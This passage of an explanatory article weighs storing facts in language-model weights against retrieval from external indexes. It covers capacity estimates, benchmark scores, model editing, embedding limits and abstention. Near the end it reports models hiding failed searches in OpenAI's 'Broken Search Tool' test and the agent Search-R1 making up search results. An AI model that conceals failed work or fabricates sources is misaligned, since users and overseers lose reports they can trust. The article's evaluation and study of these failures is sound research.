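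Reaching that level took 1,000 exposures to each fact, in the same or different words. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, would present the capital of the United States a million times. Obscure facts get far fewer exposures.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with ten billion parameters can store 20 billion bits. A birthday without the year takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, so the model could hold roughly 2.35 billion birthdays. But a list of dates is useless unless the model also knows whose they are, and names take up space as well. Allen-Zhu and Li give an approximate formula for the total:

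$$N \log_2 \frac{N_0}{N} + N \log_2 D$$

Here $N$ is the number of people, $N_0$ is the number of possible names and $D$ is the number of possible dates. The full version also counts the bits needed to learn which values exist, but these are negligible here. Suppose there are a trillion possible names, made from 10,000 first names, 10,000 middle names and 10,000 surnames. If we mark a billion of them on an alphabetical list of all trillion, neighboring marks are 1,000 places apart on average. The formula gives about 10 bits for recording such a gap. An exact count gives 11.4 bits, because the gaps vary in length. Each person then takes about 20 bits, and the model can hold one billion people instead of 2.35 billion. Adding the year, with the 67,200 possible birth dates used in the experiments, lowers the number to about 720 million.

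The quality of the training data can matter more than the names. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much "junk" that contained nothing worth learning. At 100 exposures, the junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Starting each useful text with a marker, such as "wikipedia.org", reduced the loss to a factor of 2, and the model learned on its own which marker signaled useful text. The table extrapolates these ratios from much smaller models to the ten-billion-parameter model and the trillion possible names.

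| Exposures per useful fact | Other training text | Bits per parameter | People whose name and birthday fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 2 | 1 billion |
| 100 | None | 1 | 480 million |
| 1,000 | Seven parts junk | 0.77 | 360 million |
| 100 | Seven parts junk, useful text marked | 0.5 | 230 million |
| 100 | Seven parts junk | 0.05 | 20 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a well-trained model with seven billion parameters could hold. The estimate is rough because it assumes less than one bit of knowledge per word.

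Other measurements point to a similar scale. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure covers what a model has memorized about its training texts beyond what it could infer from general patterns, which may not be facts that a question can extract. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. That size appears feasible, since Jackson and colleagues, in their 2025 announcement of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, cite Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has three trillion parameters.

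A model can have a large capacity for facts without needing much computation for each answer. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward networks into groups and uses only some of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 such groups used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but its capacity fell only by a factor of 1.3. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 did not reduce capacity, although going down to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. A large model is therefore unlikely to run out of space in its weights for facts that its training data repeat often.

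### Closed-book scores on SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA Verified tests how well models use this capacity to answer questions about obscure subjects. One question is how many games the basketball player Matija Radović played for Hofstra in the 2017–18 season. The benchmark is a cleaned version of SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024 with 4,326 questions.

Haas and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions. They first kept only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), which left 2,664. They dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI developers' use of their sites, and 637 to balance the topics and types of answer. Next they compared the answer key with the source pages and with the results of models that could search the web, and removed 145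 questions whose answers were ambiguous or in conflict. Finally, they discarded 73 questions that all the leading models answered correctly.

They also changed the grading. The answer to a question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, but the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Such ranges alone raised the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%, so strict grading had accounted for part of its apparent lack of knowledge. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as an abstention.

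When Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. The benchmark is therefore a sample of hard questions, and a score of 70% on it doesn't mean a model gets 30% of ordinary questions wrong.

Scores have risen quickly for Google's models. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) lists an accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which made almost two-fifths fewer errors. In 2026, DeepSeek published a comparison that puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6%, DeepSeek's own V4 Pro at 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 46.2% and GPT-5.4 at 45.3%. OpenAI's model had not improved on this measure, as GPT-5 had scored 50.9% in the 2025 tests by Haas and colleagues.

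Differences between companies' models are hard to interpret because some models guess more readily than others. Epoch AI, a research organization, runs the benchmark that Haas and colleagues built and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that a wrong answer carried no penalty and that they should give their best guess. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch retired the older scores.

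Comparing models within one family avoids most of this problem. In the tests by Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted at least 96% of the questions, but Pro answered 55.3% correctly and Flash 27.8%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of parameters among models with public weights. Both results fit the capacity experiments, although larger models usually also receive more training.

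### Why a model that can search still needs stored facts

A model that can search still has to understand the question, which is one argument for storing obscure facts in its weights. A developer might otherwise consider this a waste of space, because scores on SimpleQA Verified became nearly perfect when Haas and colleagues let models use tools such as search. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a user asks about "MCP" in a context where it clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools and data. A model that does not recognize the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, and even a search engine that works perfectly can then return nothing useful.

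Stored knowledge also helps a model evaluate search results. If a search returns a page that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a model whose weights store Canberra as the capital has a reason to look for a second source. A model with no stored facts about the subject can compare pages with one another, but if it finds only one, it has nothing to check that page against. A model that can answer from its weights also saves the time and money a search would take.

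Scores from Google DeepMind's benchmark suite are consistent with this argument. One test consists of closed-book questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. In another, every model uses the same search tool to answer questions that often require several facts in sequence. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the closed-book test and 83.8% with search, while GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. The model with better closed-book recall also did better with search, but its lead shrank from about 21 percentage points to 6. A comparison of two models cannot establish the cause, since Gemini 3 Pro may also be better at planning searches or reading pages.

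The MCP example supports the limited conclusion that, to frame a query, a model needs a field's vocabulary and a general sense of its subject, but not facts such as how many games a college basketball player appeared in. Jackson and colleagues themselves suggest that a model with less knowledge may suit work with search tools if it reliably recognizes when to use them.

### From average accuracy to a single answer

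A user cannot tell from an average over 1,000 questions whether a particular answer is right. If a model is correct 75.6% of the time and sounds equally confident throughout, nothing distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones.

Defenders of parametric memory can point out that a model's capacity to store facts depends on how often it sees them in training, so its errors should be concentrated among facts that the training data seldom mention. SimpleQA Verified consists largely of such facts. Leading models score so well on the older benchmarks TriviaQA and Natural Questions that Haas and colleagues consider them of little further use for comparing those models. A model is therefore much more likely to name a national capital correctly than an accuracy of 75.6% would suggest, though it may be less reliable than that on a question about Radović's season.

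This reply helps only if the user or the model can tell whether a question is familiar or obscure. A model might answer 60 familiar questions with 99% accuracy and 40 obscure ones with 32% accuracy, for an overall score of 72%. Abstaining on the obscure questions would raise the accuracy of the answers it gives to 99% without changing the facts stored in its weights. If it answers everything, the user faces a 28% chance of error without knowing which answers are more likely to be wrong.

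In 2025, models could not yet make that separation well. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and was right on 54.1% of those. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted nearly all of them and was right on 55.9%. Claude Opus 4 avoided many false answers by declining so often, but the answers it did give were still unreliable. More recent models may do better. Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, published that November, that benchmark results rated the new model as the least likely to hallucinate.

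## The case for keeping facts in an external index

Researchers who favor an external index object that nobody can open a large model's weights, find one of the billions of facts they may store, see where it came from and replace it. An index holds facts as text that people can read and edit.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about the town library in the earlier example. When Maria Lund returns as its head in January 2026, someone edits the staff page, software computes a new embedding for the changed passage, and the next search can return the new text. If a page contains private information, deleting the page keeps it out of later searches. The assistant can link to the page behind an answer, and the library can add a million pages without a larger model.

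These advantages apply only to what the model takes from the index. Deleting a page from the index does not remove anything the model learned from that page in training. A link shows what the software retrieved, but the model may not have relied on it.

### How retrieval became a separate component

The main early systems date from 2020 to 2022, and Singh and colleagues review them briefly. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues built kNN-LM, which goes through a text collection and stores a vector for the context at each position, together with the token that came next. When the model generates text, kNN-LM finds the stored contexts closest to the current one and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution. It then blends this with the model's own prediction:

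$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, the weight given to the stored contexts, $\lambda$, was 0.25. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.40 and the stored contexts give it 0.90, the blended probability is $0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.525$.

REALM, from 2020, trained a retriever together with a model that fills in hidden words, so the retriever learned to find passages that made those words easier to predict. In the same year, Lewis and colleagues' RAG system used retrieved passages to generate answers. In 2022, RETRO searched a database of trillions of tokens and matched larger models that had no database. Atlas, from the same year, could learn a task from a few examples, and its developers could update the index without retraining the generator.

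### A proof that lookup needs fewer parameters

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the argument about size. In its setup, each fact has a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany". The values are arbitrary, so any combination is possible, and the model has to return every value correctly.

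The limit on memorization comes from counting. A model with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. Each possible set of facts needs its own setting, because a single setting always gives the same answers. If $\mathcal N$ is the set of names, $\mathcal A$ the set of attributes and $\mathcal V_a$ the set of possible values for attribute $a$, then

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{|\mathcal N|}{b} \sum_{a \in \mathcal A} \log_2 |\mathcal V_a|$$

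In the experiments, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That makes about 2.5 billion combinations, or 31.2 bits per person. At the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 2 bits per parameter, storing these facts for 10,000 people takes at least 156,000 parameters, and storing them for 20,000 people takes twice as many.

For lookup, Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer every question about any such database, however many names and values it contains. In their construction, some attention heads recognize the attribute from the fixed wording of the question. The model then writes the start of a database query, copies the name from the question into it, and copies the returned value into its answer, so it never has to store a name or a value. The number of parameters still grows with the square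 of the number of attributes the model can be asked about.

*T1* (2025) reports a similar result for arithmetic, where a model with a tool that checks whether a + b = c doesn't need to memorize a table of sums.

Houliston and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, by looking for the smallest model that could recall at least 95% of a set of facts. When models had to memorize the facts, that size grew by about 8 parameters per fact, or roughly one bit per parameter. When models could query a database, the size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, models with database access still memorized and did badly on databases they had not seen in training, but with more facts they learned to write queries that also worked on new databases.

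The team also fine-tuned existing models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 50,000 invented facts. Memorizing the facts lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The smaller models lost the most, and even the larger ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Odonnat (2026) concludes that it is "better to learn to use tools than to memorize facts".

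The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than that. It assumes a database that returns the right value for every well-formed query, whereas a RAG system searches loosely worded passages and may miss the one it needs. The lower bound also falls when facts are related. In one experiment, smaller models could memorize the data when members of the same family tended to share a birthplace, address and occupation. A model with seven billion parameters may also have room for everything in English Wikipedia, so the limit matters less for well-known facts than for obscure or private ones, which are far more numerous.

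### What it costs to change a fact in the weights

Capacity is no help when a stored fact becomes outdated. Retraining a large model for each change would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit the weights directly. Most follow the approach that Meng and colleagues used to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, describe it, an editor picks a weight matrix $W$ in a middle layer and looks for a change $\Delta$ that minimizes

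$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=n+1}^{n+u} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_j - m_j \rVert_2$$

In the first sum, $k_i$ is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject's name, and $m_i$ is an output vector that leads the model to the new answer. The second sum covers unrelated text, for which the matrix should keep its old outputs.

The formula doesn't require the model to understand the new fact. After one test edit changes a model's answer about the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When Liu and colleagues used "is not English" as the edit, the model still answered that her language was English. All nine methods they tested failed on negated questions in all four datasets. The methods also did much worse when the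 model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false, which suggests that the edit mainly associates a name with a word.

A model edited many times in sequence can forget earlier edits and lose general abilities, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). In tests with 10,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, applying the edits as a batch worked better than applying them in sequence, but facts do not all change at once. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits cause this damage by gradually distorting the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Its method, REVIVE, filters out the part of each edit that interferes with those directions, which preserves general abilities much better over long sequences of edits.

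Fine-tuning a model on new facts, the older alternative to an external index, can make it hallucinate more. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied how many fine-tuning questions concerned facts the model did not already know. The model learned those answers more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its wrong answers to questions about facts it had known before increased roughly linearly. One explanation is that such training teaches a model to give answers its stored knowledge does not support.

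In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) linked 432,562 facts from Wikipedia into a network and fine-tuned four models on altered ones, such as Lyon being the capital of France. Each update used 150 questions about the altered fact and 500 others meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The team then repeated questions the model had previously answered correctly about facts up to five links from the altered one. In a pool of about 139,000 such checks, roughly 36% of the answers had become wrong.

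Popular facts, meaning those whose answer also appears in many other facts, changed more often than obscure ones, which counts against the view that frequent repetition makes a fact secure. The 36% may overstate the damage from ordinary updates, because the new facts were false and the scoring required an exact match with an accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the forgetting by training the model to keep its original answers to a small set of popular questions.

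Training on ordinary text also has side effects. In *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), further training on Wikipedia raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score by 4.8 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 8.5 points on another.

### Designs between weights and an index

Several systems from 2026 try to keep some benefits of an index without searching a large one for every answer.

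Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, use retrieval only during training. Their system, ResMem, has a frozen language model predict Wikipedia text twice, once with retrieved passages placed before the text and once without. A separate 1.5-billion-parameter network learns to adjust the scores of the second prediction to match the first. When answering questions, the model uses this network and no index. On 38,627 questions, ResMem corrected 704 of the model's wrong answers and made 381 correct ones wrong. An earlier design, trained to imitate a kNN-LM search, corrected 633 and made 482 wrong. The passages affect ResMem's predictions only through its weights, so its facts can't easily be corrected and its answers don't link to sources.

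Mixture-of-Memories also has networks trained to imitate retrieval, but it adds a small store of written questions and answers. The software finds the entry closest to a new question, and a simple classifier estimates whether that entry's answer is right. If the estimate is high enough, the system copies the stored answer; otherwise, the networks answer alone. Lu and colleagues added 200 facts that each of two models had got wrong, and accuracy on them rose from 0.5% to at least 99.5%. Of 400 answers that had been correct before, only one changed. The test repeated the exact questions in the store, so it did not measure how well the system handles rewording. People can correct an entry and see its source, but the store lacks an index's ability to grow, because the system becomes more likely to pick the wrong entry as more are added.

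*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apple design that turns a model's feed-forward networks into a lookup table. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, these networks receive only the token itself, without information from the surrounding text, so developers can compute their output for every token in the vocabulary in advance and store it on a disk. When the researchers halved the strength of this memory, accuracy fell by 39% on basic science questions but by only 3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. The design predicts text less well than an ordinary transformer with the same total number of parameters, but better than one with about as many parameters as remain after the table moves to disk. The table contains vectors for tokens such as "the", so nobody can read a fact in it, correct it or trace it to a document. Adding new documents requires more training,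 as it does for an ordinary model.

### What an index costs

Lu and colleagues measured the delay that retrieval adds to a model with 7 billion parameters. Their RAG system placed five Wikipedia passages before each question.

| System | Time to first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 32 ms | 53 |
| Mixture-of-Memories | 45 ms | 35 |
| RAG | 135 ms | 25 |
| kNN-LM | 130 ms | 9 |

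A person asking one question will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second. The added time matters more for a company that answers millions of questions, or for an agent that searches dozens of times before it replies. Part of that time comes from longer prompts, since the model has to process every retrieved passage. Han and colleagues allowed their RAG system prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 384 for the methods that answered without retrieved text.

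The storage an index needs depends heavily on its type. Han and colleagues report that a BM25 index of English Wikipedia takes 16.7 GB, not much more than the 14 GB of weights in the model that Lu and colleagues used. The kNN datastore, which keeps a long vector for every token, took 570 GiB for about one sixty-fourth of Wikipedia. At that rate, all of Wikipedia would need around 36 TiB, although compression can greatly shrink the vectors. Storage is therefore a much stronger objection to kNN-LM than to searching passages of text.

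An index also has to contain the right information, and somebody has to maintain it. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues searched doesn't record who took office in 2019. Correcting one document may not be enough. If ten other pages still list Paul Okoro as head of the library, a search may return one of those instead of the corrected staff page.

Even a relevant-looking passage can lead to a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues asked who was originally cast as Indiana Jones. Their RAG system found passages that contained both the character's name and the words "originally was cast", but these words referred to Paul Picerni and a different role, and the system returned his name. Without retrieval, the same model gave another wrong answer, Steve McQueen. Mixture-of-Memories gave the correct answer, Tom Selleck, from its store of written facts.

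## The case that retrieval moves errors instead of removing them

Skeptics of retrieval argue that it replaces the mistakes a model would have made from memory with new ones, such as the mistake about Indiana Jones. The search may miss the right passage, the model may misread it, or the model may guess when the passages don't answer the question.

### When retrieval raises accuracy

Let $r$ be the probability that the text the model receives contains the correct answer. Let $u$ be the model's accuracy when the text does contain it, $f$ its accuracy when the text does not, and $m$ its closed-book accuracy on the same questions. Retrieval raises accuracy only if

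$$r\,u + (1-r)\,f > m$$

If, for example, $r = 0.85$, $u = 0.95$ and $f = 0.30$, the left side is 0.8075 + 0.045, so the system answers about 85% of questions correctly. Retrieval then raises accuracy by about 65 percentage points on an obscure fact that the model recalls 20% of the time, but lowers it by about 14 points on a famous fact that the model recalls 99% of the time.

The accuracy estimate for the famous case is too low, because a model that reliably recalls a fact will usually still give it when the passages omit it. With $f$ at 0.90, accuracy is 94%, still below 99%. A better search engine would not close the gap, because the left side is an average of $u$ and $f$ and can never exceed the larger of the two.

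For the obscure fact, retrieval cuts the share of questions without a correct answer from 80% to about 15%, so the skeptics are right only about the errors that remain. Of those 15 points, 10.5 come from retrieved text that lacked the answer and 4.25 from the model failing to give an answer that the text contained. Results can also be much better. Models that could search scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, but Haas and colleagues built that benchmark from questions whose answers appear on known web pages, which makes $r$ high.

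### What one embedding search can return

Most RAG systems search by comparing embeddings, and this limits $r$ in a way that better training cannot fully remove. Suppose each embedding were a single number, three documents had the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the search scored each document by multiplying its number by the query's. A positive query would rank them 3, 2, 1 and a negative query would rank them 1, 2, 3, so no query could return documents 1 and 3 as the top two.

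Longer embeddings allow more combinations, though never an unlimited number. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider $n$ documents whose embeddings have $d$ numbers and length 1. They require the $k$ relevant documents to outscore all the others by at least $2\gamma$. If every possible set of $k$ documents is the result of some query, then

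$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. Each set needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores keeps any two of these vectors at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around them therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. The right side is the volume of the large ball divided by the volume of a small one, and the number of small balls cannot exceed this ratio.

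For ten million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the formula requires at least 14 dimensions to be able to return any pair of documents, 521 for any set of 100, and 4,257 for any set of 1,000. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The theorem is a weak objection when a single passage answers the question, because the minimum is then only seven dimensions.

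In practice, vectors need many more dimensions than the theorem's minimum. Weller and colleagues used no text and let an optimizer adjust the vectors directly until they returned every pair in a small collection. For 100 documents the theorem's minimum is 4 dimensions, but the optimizer needed more than 18. A curve fitted to these results suggests that 1,024 dimensions are enough to return every pair from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions are enough for about 250 million. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small collections tested, but if it holds, 1,024 dimensions would be too few for the 21 million passages that Lewis and colleagues searched.

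The team then wrote a test in ordinary language, called LIMIT. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles of invented people and what they like, and its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes apples?" Each query has two correct profiles, drawn from a set of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair in that set. The best embedding models placed at most about 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. When the researchers removed every profile except those 46, the best model still placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results.

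The failure on LIMIT reflects both the limited dimension of the embeddings and weaknesses in how current models turn text into vectors. Larger embeddings scored better, so dimension matters. But the theorem does not fully explain the failure, because 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 profiles when the vectors can be placed freely, and the embedding models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Unfamiliar material does not explain it either. Training a model on similar examples raised the share of right profiles in its top ten from almost zero to only 2.8%, although the model could learn the task when trained on the test questions themselves.

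### Ways around the limit

Defenders of retrieval can reply that a system doesn't have to rely on a single embedding search. BM25, the keyword method, in effect gives each word its own dimension, and it came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But it does poorly when the wording changes. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's by 38.9%. A system that runs both searches covers some of the gaps in each.

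Reranking also avoids the limit, because the reranker processes the question and the documents together. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and matched every query correctly. At the scale of a real index, though, a reranker gets only the documents that an earlier search has fetched, so it cannot recover the right document if that search missed it.

An agent can search again with different words. The theorem restricts what one query can return, so an agent can split "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels", a query from an existing test set, into two searches and merge the results. If a second attempt independently had an 85% chance of success, $r$ in the example would rise to almost 98% and accuracy to 94%. Real attempts are less independent. Searching again can't find a document that is missing from the index, and "Who likes apples?" can't be split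 into separate searches.

But accuracy falls when a question needs several facts. If an answer depends on three searches, each with an 85% chance of finding its passage, all three succeed only 61% of the time, and accuracy in the example drops to 70%.

The agent also has to realize that there is something to look up. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) tested agents on requests for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice. For example, someone planning a trip may not know that a museum has temporarily closed. The agents could easily find such changes when asked about them directly, but they scored up to 27.5 points lower when the request did not mention the event, even at high reasoning effort. In more than half of the failures, the agent had not searched directly for whether the relevant fact had changed, so a better index would not have helped.

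### Reading what the search returns

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates failed searches from failed reading by calling the supplied text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so this label differs slightly from the condition behind $r$. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label large sets of questions after finding that it agreed with human judgments on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

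The larger models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well when the text was sufficient, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some of these errors happened because a model combined facts incorrectly or got the arithmetic wrong. Others were due to faults in the data, where the supplied text conflicted with the benchmark's answer key.

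More recent evidence suggests that models read passages less accurately once they have given an answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Ganguly, 2026) tested models on BrowseComp-Plus questions they had answered wrongly closed-book. Each model was given its wrong answer as its own earlier reply, along with passages that contained the right answer. A confident earlier reply lowered the accuracy of Nemotron, an open-weight model, by 16.1 percentage points. If $u$ fell that much in the example above, overall accuracy would drop from 85% to 72%. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, lost 12.6. In that condition, gpt-oss abstained more often than it repeated the mistake, so its false answers increased by less than its accuracy fell.

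Ganguly also tested agents that ran their own searches. Putting a page with the answer at the top of the results often made little difference because the agent never opened it. Placing the decisive passage in the prompt raised accuracy by 51.0 points over neutral delivery for Qwen3.5 and by 22.4 points for Nemotron. Even then, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. A search engine's success rate can therefore overstate $r$, which counts only text that reaches the model.

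These experiments use only questions the models had already got wrong, so they probably understate how well the same models read passages about easier questions. They do resemble a common situation, in which a user doubts an answer and asks the assistant to check it.

Developers can raise $r$ by supplying more passages, but the model then has more to read. Joren and colleagues cite earlier research on the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models overlook information far from either end of a long prompt. They also found that raising the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient text, while going up to 10,000 had practically no further effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect result on the 46 profiles shows that a newer model can use a long prompt without missing anything, at least when the documents are plain lists of likes, which are easier to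 search than a long report full of similar clauses.

### When the passages do not settle the question

Insufficient text is common even in well-known benchmarks. Each question in Musique combines two to four facts, and the 20 passages supplied with a question were insufficient 55.4% of the time. An $r$ of 0.85 would therefore be far too high there. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient.

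Parametric memory accounts for much of this, but models also correctly answered some questions they had missed closed-book. A guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Passages that contain only part of the answer can also help. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played on the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, and a model that remembered the series could supply the role.

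On many of the questions with insufficient text, all the models gave a wrong answer when they could have abstained. Adding passages also made the models abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident. The wrong answers on insufficient text support this better than the overall drop in abstention, which is weak evidence because a model should abstain less when passages answer the question.

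Making the model abstain whenever the text is insufficient would throw away the 35–62% of answers in those cases that were correct. The researchers instead trained a small statistical model to predict false answers from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. Abstaining when the predicted risk was high raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%.

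A search tool normally returns its top passages even when the index contains no answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens if the tool instead reports that it found no answer. The study ran 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA against an index of 21 million passages, with and without the passages that answer each question. Without those passages, two Qwen3 models abstained on 23% of questions on average. When the tool returned a one-sentence refusal, they abstained on 97%, and their wrong answers fell by almost as much as their abstentions rose. Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate rose from 28% to 57%. The search agent Search-R1 ignored the refusal and made up search results.

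The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also rarely abstained after a refusal, but they answered from memory. That may be the better response, because the fact was missing only from the index. If a model recognizes every failed search and answers from memory instead, then $f$ equals $m$, and retrieval would raise accuracy on any question that the model answers better with the right page than without it ($u > m$), however often the search fails.

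Such a system needs a reliable way to detect a miss. In the experiment, Selvendran knew which questions had no answer in the index. Detectors that a real search tool could use, from a simple one based on search scores to a language model acting as judge, did much worse. They also sometimes make the tool refuse when the right passage is there, which deprives the user of a correct answer. For models that respond to a refusal, the weak point is now the search tool's ability to recognize that it has found nothing useful.

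### Guessing after a failed search

Even a model that can detect a failed search may have learned to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis also covers models that search, and that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't fix errors such as miscounting the letters in a word, where the prompt already contains the information.

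The earlier example shows how this affects a RAG system. The table compares a model that guesses whenever the text lacks the answer with one that abstains. It assumes all reading errors are wrong answers.

| When the text lacks the answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model guesses | 85.25% | 14.75% | 0% | 100% |
| The model abstains | 80.75% | 4.25% | 15% | 22% |

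The guessing model scores 4.5 points higher on a benchmark that counts only correct answers, but it gives more than three times as many false answers. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the model that doesn't report its failed searches. The false answers may also come with links, which a user could take as evidence that the search succeeded.

OpenAI's "Broken Search Tool" evaluation, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), tests for a related failure. A model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge this. It could pass by answering from memory and telling the user that it couldn't search.

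At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Two smaller models, added on September 22 with a slightly updated version of the test, also failed less often than their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

These ratios show rapid progress between generations but not how often the failures still occur, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such deception, so users of those products may see fewer failures. The test also covers an unusually obvious kind of failure, a tool that doesn't work. But a search that returns ten passages about the wrong person looks much like one that succeeded.

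## Whether the facts a model gets wrong are missing from its weights

When a model gives a wrong closed-book answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled in response to the question. Accuracy scores count both failures the same way, but the remedies differ. If the fact is missing, developers need to add training data, use a larger model or give the model a document to read. If the fact is stored, they can train the model to use its memory better or let it generate more text before it answers.

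Google Research built a benchmark called WikiProfile to test whether the facts a model gets wrong are missing from its weights, and published the first results in February 2026. The benchmark has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, which is text a model generates before its final answer. They collected eight answers to each question from every model in both modes, about 4.5 million in all, and used another language model to grade them.

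### One fact, ten questions

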